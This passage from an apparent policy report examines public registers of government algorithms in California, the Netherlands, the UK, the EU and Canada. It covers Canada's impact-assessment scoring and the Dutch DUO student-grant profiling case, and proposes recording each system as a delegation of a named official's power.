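It would be better to keep the office-holder as the entry and list the program beneath it. In the imaginary benefits office, the line for the director's power to verify claims would show that risk-scoring model 3.2 selects advance requests for examination, under an arrangement the director signed on 1 April 2025. It would link to a fuller record with the reason for the arrangement, its end date and how to withdraw it. Readers could still see that the director is answerable, and a change of model would require a new line. Tools that only draft or recommend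 would need a separate list, because they would not fall under any legal power.

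## Which systems get into a public register

A system gets into a public register only if somebody in the organisation knows that it exists, judges that it meets the register's definition, and reports it. Losses compound across these three steps, so if nine in ten systems got through each one, the register would list about 73% of the systems it should. Someone else may then check the reports, which can recover some of the missing systems, but only if the checkers also look at organisations that reported nothing.

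California and the Netherlands show how systems can be left out of public registers. California law requires state agencies to report high-risk systems, but they reported none in the first year. Dutch public bodies register systems without a general legal duty to do so, and they told auditors about hundreds they had not registered.

### What California's law counts

Assembly Bill 302 (AB 302), signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to make an inventory of the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The department must report on it to the legislature every year until 2029. Under California's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, which contains the bill's rules, a system belongs in the inventory if it meets all of these conditions:

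- It is a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.
- It issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
- The agency uses it to assist or replace a discretionary human decision.
- It materially affects people.
- The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care, or in criminal justice.

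The law exempts spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases, among other things.

The word "assist" makes the definition broad enough that an agency cannot leave a system out merely by giving a member of staff the final say. The imaginary benefits office would probably have to report its scoring tool, because the tool's score determines whose payment staff hold back. Its case agent is harder to classify because a recommendation to refuse a claim is a simplified output, but the office could argue that a long case file is not.

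The definition depends partly on technique, so it can also exclude crude methods, however much harm they do. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, and an agency could argue that this is the work of a calculator.

The law does not cover the University of California, the legislature or the courts. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state politics, notes that the law also excludes local governments and school districts, although police forces and teachers use AI. It is unclear whether the law applies to Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace. CalMatters wrote that the marketplace did not have to report, but the technology department surveyed it in both years.

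Agencies get limited help with the definition. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three systems that would count: one that recommends approving or denying benefits, one that ranks job applicants, and one that identifies suspects for the police. For help interpreting the law, the department refers agencies to their own lawyers.

### A first count of zero

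The California Department of Technology published the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System*, in January 2025. Of 204 agencies, 198 answered the survey, and none reported a high-risk system.

At least two agencies had well-known systems that seemed to fit. The corrections department had used a tool called COMPAS to score prisoners for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had stopped payments to 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. CalMatters reported that about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. When its journalists asked in 2025 whether the software was still running, the department refused to answer, saying the information could help criminals.

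These agencies very likely knew about the systems. The corrections department, for example, says that state regulations require it to use COMPAS. The agencies probably left the systems out because somebody decided that they did not meet the definition, or filled in the form without asking the staff who used them. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and said, "I only know what they report back up to us."

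Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, used the state's public records rules to request the data behind the report. As they describe in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use*, they received a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" beside each agency. They found no sign that the technology department had inquired further. A reader of that spreadsheet cannot tell whether an agency searched its systems and found nothing, read the definition narrowly, or did not search at all. If agencies had to name the systems they considered and give a reason for excluding each one, others could challenge a "no".

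Other evidence suggested that zero was wrong. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's algorithms under a separate bill, which used a similar definition, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat said he could not fully explain the difference and suggested that agencies might have had future systems in mind.

### Six systems a year later

The second inventory appeared in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* covers 182 agencies, fewer than before partly because the campuses of California State University now answered as one. The department excused seven, including a historical records board that no longer existed and that it had listed a year earlier as failing to respond. Four agencies reported systems, of which six were in use:

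| Agency | System | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | COMPAS | Scores prisoners' needs and recommends a rehabilitation plan |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | California Static Risk Assessment | Predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested for a felony within three years |
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
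| California State University | Proctorio | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| California State University | Turnitin's AI writing detector | Estimates whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
| Employment Development Department | Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk |

The inventory also lists a tool in development that checks cannabis packaging and a discontinued trial of a chatbot for screening job applications.

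Some of these systems leave staff little discretion. A prisoner with the highest score on the static risk assessment cannot join the programmes that let people serve the end of a sentence in the community, and faces the strictest supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

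KPBS reported that the technology department attributed the longer list to more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies. The department now checked whether a system's automated features were switched on, whether the output materially affected people, in which areas of life, and whether staff acted on a simple output at once or weighed a more complex one in a wider review. But it met only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so the meetings could confirm or remove an entry but cannot explain why four agencies reported systems after reporting none the year before. Press coverage of the first report may have contributed.

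The interviews led six agencies to withdraw seven systems from the list (KPBS counted six), and the department agreed with every withdrawal. Most of the reasons are convincing. The transport department's two tools supported general research and did not assess individuals. Another agency had reported its cybersecurity software, and the California Science Center had bought a system whose automated features were switched off.

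Two other withdrawals depended on the wording of the law. The Department of Rehabilitation had reported a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", then concluded that the system only compiled data, which the law exempts. The state's health care access agency withdrew its funding portal because the portal used no machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". The portal may affect applicants just as much if it determines eligibility by simpler rules.

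The published reasons for excluding systems are the best feature of the second report, because anyone who knows one of these systems can now dispute its exclusion. But an agency that reported a doubtful system had to attend a meeting and explain itself in public, and it could have avoided both by answering "no" from the start. This encourages agencies not to report systems they are unsure about.

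Some systems are probably still missing from the register. Copeland and Glaberson name two that agencies did not report. One is used to assess how much home care disabled people receive, and the other sorts people by risk in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. KPBS adds several projects using generative AI, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees that can draft documents and research policy.

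General-purpose assistants are hard to place in an inventory of high-risk systems, because whether one counts as high-risk depends on what each employee asks it to do. ChatGPT became part of a consequential decision at the National Endowment for the Humanities when one man pasted in a list of grants. California has a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which the governor ordered in 2023, but the state's technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

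### Known but unregistered in the Netherlands

The Dutch national register is open to all levels of government and to algorithms that are not AI. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems they were using or had used, but only 5% of these were in the register. The rest were missing even though someone knew about them and was willing to tell an auditor.

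The 5% figure makes coverage look somewhat worse than it was, because the 433 systems included 167 experiments and 141 that the organisations no longer used. About two-thirds of the 433 mainly served internal processes and did not directly affect the public. But even if all the registered systems were among the roughly 125 that were neither experimental nor discontinued, the register would have held fewer than one in five of those.

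The Court of Audit also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. High-risk systems have to meet extra conditions under the EU's AI Act, so choosing a lower category saves work. The organisations rated most of their systems "minimal risk", and they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. Many of these systems transcribe speech or anonymise documents, so the classification may often be right, but nobody had done the work needed to show that it was right for the others.

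Estimates of coverage vary with what people count. *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), by the transparency campaign group Open State, put coverage at 2% of the government's "impactful" algorithms after two years. Open State had to estimate the total number of such algorithms, so its figure is much less certain than the Court of Audit's.

By July 2025 the register had 1,000 entries. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, still thought progress was too slow and called for a legal duty to register. Its *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) reports that more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. The authority cited Amsterdam and the customs service as good examples.

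In September 2025 the Dutch interior ministry told parliament that it would not make registration a legal duty for the time being (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Officials had concluded that legislation would slow registration and require a costly system of supervision. The ministry preferred agreements between public bodies, a common framework that auditors could check against, and yearly progress reports. It also pointed out that the register had grown since the start of that year, when it had 675 entries.

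The Algorithm Register has kept growing and had 1,424 entries in early March 2026. But the total is a poor measure of how well the register covers the systems that matter most. Of the ten most recently changed entries, two were classed as impactful, including one for a system that supports decisions on Schengen visas. The other eight included a payroll platform and a program that blacks out personal details in documents. An entry can also cover more than one system. One of Amsterdam's, for example, gives an overview of several kinds of image recognition.

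The Dutch central government has set its bodies a deadline of the end of 2026 to register a more important group of algorithms, those used to select people or cases for checks, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). The bodies may leave out details that fraudsters could exploit, such as selection criteria. They can publish a shorter entry for this reason without concealing the system's existence, which California's unemployment agency tried to hide.

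Weeks before the deadline, at least one sensitive algorithm was still missing from the register. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits office has used a program to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found through the algorithm. The Court of Audit publicly criticised the program in May 2025, partly because fraud investigators could also see the advisers' notes. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) relayed a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, despite the audit.

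Purchased software can be left out of a register because the organisation using it has no process for registering it. In October 2026 the central government's internal auditors published a review of 37 register entries from ten national organisations. Five of the ten had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot (Gemeente.nu, *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek*, 2026). It was not always clear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so each could leave the job to the other. All ten organisations already had entries to review, and those with none may well be less organised. One of the ten assigned responsibility for each algorithm separately, which took more work but made a particular person answerable for a missing entry.

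### The British standard

The UK requires some public bodies to register algorithmic tools, under government policy rather than statute. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public records about these tools. Central departments have had to use it since 2024, as have national public bodies that provide services or deal directly with the public. Other bodies, such as local councils, can use it voluntarily.

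The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact with the public directly, such as chatbots. The first group includes DWP's model for checking Universal Credit advances. Departments can withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, for example to protect national security or the detection of crime. Departments face no fine for publishing nothing, so enforcement depends on pressure from ministers, parliament and the press.

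The number of published records grew from 59 in May 2025 to 125 by spring 2026. Coverage may have improved just as fast, but the records alone cannot show this because no one has published a count of the tools that fall within the standard.

### Registration under the EU's AI Act

Article 71 of the AI Act provides for a European database of high-risk systems, run by the Commission. Article 49, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to register it before putting it on the market or into service. The duty covers systems in listed fields such as education, employment and public benefits. A public authority that uses such a system must also register its use. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

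The 2024 text also covers the step at which California's systems dropped out. If a provider concludes that a system in one of the listed fields is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, Article 49 still requires the provider to register it. This creates a public record of the decision that regulators and competitors can question, but there is no such record if the provider never considers the system to fall within a listed field.

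A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in the listed fields to 2 December 2027. From that month, certain organisations must also complete an impact test before they use a high-risk system, and the Dutch data protection authority has urged them to start preparing (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

The European database will not replace national registers. The Dutch authority points out that the database focuses on products being supplied, while an algorithm register shows what an organisation uses in its work. The database also leaves out simple decision rules that contain no AI, even if an office uses them to award or recover benefits. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging, which the Dutch register could have included.

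### Ways to find unreported systems

All these registers rely mainly on organisations to report their own systems. Other ways of searching find different systems and miss different ones.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Systems that staff recognise and are willing to name | Unnoticed functions; systems that staff define away |
| Interviews | Whether a feature is on and how staff use its output | Teams that nobody thinks to interview |
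| Procurement data | Products and suppliers the organisation pays | In-house tools, free chatbots, functions added by updates |
| Audits | Differences between files, software and practice | Organisations and systems outside the sample |
| Network scans | Connections to outside AI services, including unapproved ones | Software that runs locally; the decision it affects |
| Laws and regulations | Tools that staff are obliged to use | Tools adopted by choice |

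Procurement data can reveal possible gaps in self-reporting, such as an agency that pays for fraud-scoring software but reports no such system. But a contract proves only that the agency bought the product. Porat told CalMatters that even when an agency has a contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it". The California Science Center's purchase records would have raised a false alarm, because someone had to ask the centre's operations managers to learn that the automated features were off.

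Network scans have the opposite weakness. If the two men were using the agency's network, a log of web traffic at the humanities endowment might have shown their visits to ChatGPT, but not that they were putting the answers into a list of grants to cancel. An organisation can therefore use scans to decide whom to interview. Scans also monitor employees, who may respond by using AI on their own phones instead.

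An easier search starts from decisions instead of software. An organisation could pick out the powers in its delegation register that can seriously affect people, then ask the staff who use each power what they look at before deciding. A caseworker who has never thought of the "priority" field as an algorithm can still say that it determines which claim comes first. In California, such a search would have started with decisions on parole and unemployment benefits and reached most of the six systems quickly. This approach works less well for decisions that nobody realises the organisation is making, such as the order of a queue that no power in the register covers.

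Two independent searches also allow a rough estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose a survey of a large agency finds 40 systems and a search of its contracts finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The survey found 20 of the 30 systems in the contracts, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all systems, the agency has about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 remain to be found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kind of system, such as a free chatbot that staff use without permission.

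## What a register entry and an impact assessment ask

Public registers give a system's name, purpose and owner, but few give the law that allows its use or explain how to appeal. Canada's federal government has a register of this kind and a much longer impact assessment, which scores a department's answers and uses the score to determine a set of duties. The assessment is closer to a delegation record than the registers are, because it concerns a particular decision and names a responsible official.

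### The fields that registers share

Das and Guha searched for national and multi-country registers in June and July 2026 and gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Since every register has its own columns, they sorted the columns by meaning into 23 common fields. For example, they put columns headed "human review required" and "human intervention" into a field on human involvement. They then checked which fields each of 16 sources included.

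| Field | Sources that include it |
|---|---|
| System name | 16 |
| Responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description | 14 |
| Status, such as pilot or in use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

The common fields identify a piece of software and its owner, but the rare ones matter more to someone who wants to challenge a decision. A field for the legal basis would also let a reader use a program's entry to find, in the delegation register, the official whose power the program exercises.

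Governments do not seem to be settling on a common form. Das and Guha measured how similar two forms were by dividing the number of fields the forms shared by the number that appeared in at least one. Two forms with 10 and 13 fields, 8 of them in common, would score 8/15, or about 0.53. The average across all pairs was also about 0.53. Pairs of sources that began within two years of each other averaged 0.54 and the rest 0.50, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

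Without a common form or identifier, it is hard to tell whether two entries describe the same system. The UK's register had 133 records and a European collection had 135 for the UK, but Das and Guha could match only six. They may have missed some matches because the two sources used different names or grouped systems differently.

### Questions never asked and answers left blank

If an entry doesn't state a legal basis, either the form had no field for it or the organisation left the field empty. Das and Guha call the first a structural omission and the second a reporting omission. A government can fix a structural omission by changing the form, but to fix a reporting omission, someone has to follow up with the organisations or reject incomplete entries.

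The US inventory had the longest form, with 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had filled in each field for only 54.9% of systems. Argentina's form had five fields and Singapore's eight, all fully completed. The United States would rank last by completion, although its entries still contain more. If every field applied to every system, an average US entry would have 11 or 12 fields filled in (21 × 0.549), more than twice as many as an Argentine one. However, the fields that US agencies often left blank include the one on appeals, which no other source has.

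A blank in that field could mean that no appeal exists, that nobody knew of one, or that the system makes no decision anyone would appeal against. A form can separate these cases by offering "none", "unknown" and "not applicable" as answers.

Completion rates also count vague phrases as answers. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that many entries in Canada's register described a system's data only as, for example, "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint", which is Microsoft's file-sharing software. Readers learn almost nothing about the data from such entries.

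### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, sets management rules for federal departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about a client. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the duty by having a clerk confirm each result, as a German authority can under section 35a.

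The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risks. Answers earn points, up to a maximum for each area. The last column below gives invented scores for the imaginary benefits office's fraud-triage tool.

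| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including reasons and legal authority | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 25 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **92** |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **61** |

The calculation has four steps:

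1. Add the points from the risk questions to get the raw impact score.
2. Add the points from the mitigation questions to get the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
4. Express the result as a percentage of the maximum raw score and read off the impact level.

The benefits office's 61 mitigation points are 79.2% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction. Its 92 risk points are 54.4% of 169, which puts the tool in level III. With one more mitigation point, the office would have reached 80.5%, and the deduction would have lowered its risk score to 78.2, which is 46.3% of the maximum and falls in level II.

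The level determines the department's duties. The table combines the current score ranges with some of the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to clients | Human role | Approval to operate |
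|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and published description | A person makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and published description | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

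A single mitigation point would therefore determine whether the benefits office needed its top official's approval and whether a person had to make the final decision. The second requirement could be awkward for an office that pays the great majority of requests without a fraud check. Any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop from level III to level II in this way.

The deduction gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards. But a department just short of 80% also has a reason to describe its safeguards generously, and it fills in the form itself. Outside experts might notice, since the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review from level II upwards, but a system that scores low enough for level I needs no such review. A draft of the 2025 amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated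 Decision-Making* (2024), would have had reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system.

A department can also get a lower score because it does not know an answer, since the secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. For example, a department that buys software and cannot find out whether the algorithm keeps learning during use would score it as if the risk were at its lowest.

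The single question about the decision is worth at most 8 of the form's 169 points, while the questions about data are worth up to 55. A department that hands over a more serious decision will normally score higher on impact as well, but much of the score depends on how the project handles information.

### Two employment insurance tools

Two published assessments show how much the result depends on the version of the form. Both cover tools used in employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. One tool helps staff prioritise the recalculations that are more likely to change what a claimant receives. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this tool give a raw score of 27 and level II. The other tool identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a higher raw score, 30, but a lower level,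 I.

Assuming the percentage ranges were the same, both results can be right only if the second tool's form had a higher maximum score. The form has grown since an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. Readers therefore cannot compare two systems' scores without knowing which version each department used.

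According to the second tool's assessment, officers go ahead with a recalculation if the client asks about the file. But the tool is rated level I, which does not require the department to notify clients about the system, and people who do not know that a program has sorted their claims have little reason to ask.

### What Canada's AI Register describes

Canada published its first federal AI Register in November 2025. It covers 409 systems at 42 institutions, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), officials compiled the register from existing documents, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament, and departments then validated the data.

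This was quick to start and, unlike California's inventory, did not rely on each agency to answer a survey. But officials could include only information that somebody had already requested for another purpose.

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa counts 23 data categories, though these include French and English versions of the same category. They cover the system's name, department, users, developer, status, capabilities and data sources. Entries also show whether the system uses personal information, whether users know about it, and what results the department expects.

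Das and colleagues read all 409 entries and looked for information about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement left to staff. The entries best covered the technology and its expected benefits, such as shorter backlogs. They rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or what to do when it is wrong. Some acknowledged uncertainty by describing a tool as a pilot, but many mentioned no limitations.

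About 86% of the systems were for government employees, but these can still harm the public, because an employee may use one to make decisions about people outside government. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost no information about how officers review the flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a hint or automatically leads to a search. The agency has delegated the choice of whom to stop only if the search is automatic.

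Das and colleagues examined descriptions and did not observe anyone at work, so an entry that omits training does not prove that staff received none. Their coding also depended partly on how they interpreted the wording, and they did not measure how often different readers would have coded an entry the same way.

They also found no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications. The tool may be listed under another name, but someone who read about Chinook in the news and searched the register for that name would find nothing.

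### Systems listed and assessments published

Very few of Canada's automated tools seem to have a published assessment. Das and colleagues cite research from the Starling Centre at Western University, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. The federal register lists 409 systems.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many systems do not need an assessment. The directive covers systems in production that make or support decisions about clients. Only 39% of the register's systems, about 160, were in production, and 44% were still in development. Some of the 160 do tasks, such as translation or document search, that may never form part of a decision about a client. Nobody can calculate the true compliance rate from the register, because it does not show which systems fall under the directive.

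Scassa suggests that entries should link to any published assessment, or at least state whether the department has completed one and when it last updated it. Officials used the assessments to compile the register, so some of these links should be easy to add. If entries could also say "not required" and give a reason, outsiders could identify the systems whose assessments were missing. Readers could also dispute the reason, just as the explanations in California's second inventory let them dispute an exclusion.

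The government deliberately kept the first edition basic and wanted comments on it. A public consultation ran from January to March 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The second edition is due by the end of 2026, and in June the plan described the draft as on schedule, but there was no sign of a published second edition by early December. In the plan, the government promises information on training data, quality checks, accountability, bias and measures of success, but does not specifically mention the reason for using a system or an end date.

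### A record of a system or of a delegation

The table sets the seven questions of a delegation record against the fields that most registers share and the two Canadian documents.

| Question | Fields most registers share | Canada's register | Canada's impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the organisation delegate? | What the system does | Capabilities and expected results | The decision the system makes or supports |
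| Who delegated it? | Responsible organisation | Department | Official responsible for the programme |
| To which system and version? | Name and type of technology | Name, developer and vendor | Details of the system and algorithm |
| Within what limits? | No shared field | Intended users | Capabilities; the impact level sets the minimum human role |
| For what reason? | No shared field | Expected results only | Reasons for automation |
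| Until when? | Current status, with no end date | Current status, with no end date | Scheduled reviews |
| How can someone withdraw it? | No shared field | No field | How reversible a decision is and how clients can challenge it |

Most registers record systems and link each one to an organisation. This helps a reader decide where to send a question, but it does not show that anyone with the necessary power agreed to the arrangement. Many entries describe a delegation that has not yet begun. Among the records in Das and Guha's collection that gave a status, about half described systems in operation, and most of the others described pilots or systems still in development.

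Canada's assessment is different because it covers a decision. The department must describe the administrative decision, explain why it wants to automate it and state whether it needs new policy or legal authority. That last question could have helped Robodebt's planners in early 2015, before the warning that the law might need to change disappeared. But the assessment doesn't guarantee good reasons, since the department behind the first employment insurance tool could answer by ticking "Existing backlog of work or cases".

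The assessment is less clear about who delegated the decision. The Government of Canada form records the names of the person filling it in and the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme. That official is answerable for the system now, but a predecessor may have chosen it. The current rules also require departments to approve their assessments, which brings the document closer to a signed delegation. The secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed going further by having the assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance. But approving an assessment means accepting an account of the system's risks, which is not quite the same as authorising the system to decide.

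A small change of wording would help. A typical entry for the benefits office's tool might read: "Advances risk model. Benefits office. Machine learning. Identifies possible fraud. In use." An entry about the delegation would begin: "Since 1 April 2025 the director of benefit operations has let risk-scoring model 3.2 choose which advance requests an investigator examines." The second version shows who handed over which choice, and when. Four more fields could give the limits, reason, end date and way to withdraw. The US experience suggests that agencies would leave some blank, so a government might require these fields only for systems that affect decisions about people. Das and Guha propose a similar structure, with a short core for every system and extra modules for subjects such as risk and human involvement.

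Entries for AI agents would need the field for limits most. Scassa notes that the register will need a way to document the use of agents. "Prepares case files" would accurately describe the benefits office's case agent, but it would be just as accurate if the agent could send any number of letters or approve a payment. A reader would need the list of permitted actions to learn what the office had delegated.

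## Recording the reason for a delegation

A "reason" field on a form can collect four kinds of answer: the benefit the organisation hopes for, the law that allows the arrangement, the evidence that the system was good enough, or the alternatives the organisation rejected. The imaginary benefits office recorded evidence for fraud triage (the trial against random selection) and a rejected alternative for case preparation (the form-filling program that failed on incomplete files). It recorded no legal ground for either.

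Suppose a new director asks in 2027 whether to keep the scoring tool. The hoped-for benefit, less fraud, is little help to her because the office will want that whatever tool it uses. If the tool has no legal ground, the office has to stop using it, as Robodebt should have stopped. If the legal ground is sound, she can keep the tool or drop it, and she needs the evidence and the alternatives to decide. She can repeat the trial to see whether the tool's advantage has lasted and check whether the objections to the alternatives still hold. If the form-filling program can now handle incomplete files, the office has lost its reason for using an agent, even if the agent works as well as ever.

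People can easily mistake an improvement for evidence that the AI system caused it. DWP says its model for Universal Credit advances helped to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in those advances. Other controls may also have contributed, so the figure does not show what would happen if DWP switched the model off. DWP's comparison with a random control sample comes closer to showing this, because it isolates the effect of the model's choice of cases.

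The evidence for a delegation also includes unwelcome results. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that in February 2024 a DWP analysis of a machine learning system that vets Universal Credit payments found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it covered, including age, disability and nationality. The department concluded that these raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. A later reader needs a record of both the disparities and the department's grounds for accepting them, because those grounds may stop being true.

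Miller argues in *Beyond Capture* that organisations can preserve their communications and still lose the context that explains a decision. For *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) read AI laws and frameworks from the EU and four countries. They found that the texts clearly implied that organisations should create and preserve records, but it was hard to identify which documents would be enough.

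### DUO's missing grounds

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and the difference was at one time up to about €2,000 a year. Some students claimed the larger grant while living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, the student finance agency, DUO, used a scoring rule to help decide whose address to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule was used to score more than 350,000 students.

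The rule involved no machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit, gives the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + points for age and address history)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for research university education. If two students each had 50 points before this factor was applied, a student at one of the two lowest vocational levels would score 60 and a student at a research university would score 40. Staff then worked through the list, generally from the highest score down, and chose whom inspectors would visit. Inspectors made about 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022.

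In June 2023 journalists reported that, of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in disputes over these checks, 367 had a migration background. The education minister stopped the scoring and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) drew on 52 interviews with current and former staff and about 3,500 documents, and found no risk analysis behind the selection rules. A few officials held most of the knowledge, and two former ministry employees who had worked on the original plan declined to take part. Some of the underlying analyses were gone because their retention period had expired.

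PwC could partly reconstruct how the profile was made. Officials and fraud investigators had drawn it up in a workshop, and DUO had filled it in with data it was allowed to use. Investigators then visited about 80 addresses in a pilot, and DUO adjusted the profile. The designers also checked whether the results seemed logical to them.

The weights came from a study of 934 students in 2010, but Algorithm Audit found no documentation of how DUO had put together the comparison group. This matters because inspectors may have hand-picked some of those students. If they had visited one group more often, they would have found more misuse in it, which would have raised the group's weight and led to more visits.

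The minister at the time told parliament that the profile appeared adequate. He had some evidence, since pilots had found misuse at 28% of the selected addresses in 2010 and 41% in 2011. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) points out that he did not compare these rates with a random sample, so they could not show how much the profile helped to find misuse. The ministry and DUO apparently did not consider other methods either, such as selecting students at random.

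Random samples in 2014 and 2017 later provided the missing comparison, showing misuse among 3.6% and 3.8% of students. When DUO chose students through its full selection process, it found misuse in 38.9% of checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, about ten times the rate in the random samples. Amnesty International thinks these higher figures include students whom DUO wrongly accused, because the agency needed little proof.

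Yet the same samples gave too little support for two of the three criteria, age and education. The third, distance from the parents, had a consistent link with misuse, but only for some distances. The samples of 387 and 293 students included about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so a real link could have gone unnoticed. Algorithm Audit says that a larger sample might change the result. Evidence that a whole process works does not show that each rule in it works, so a record needs to show which kind of evidence the organisation has. In June 2024, ministers conceded in answers published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer) that education type had not been a justified criterion.

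The gap in the evidence also undermined the rule's legal basis. In 2014, students with a non-European migration background made up 22% of those receiving the larger grant but 36% of those the rule rated high or very high risk. European law can permit a neutral rule that weighs more heavily on one ethnic group, but only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and DUO had no evidence to show that it was. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and concluded that the processing was unlawful. The government apologised in March 2024. That November, it said it would reverse all decisions based on the system, under a €61 million compensation plan.

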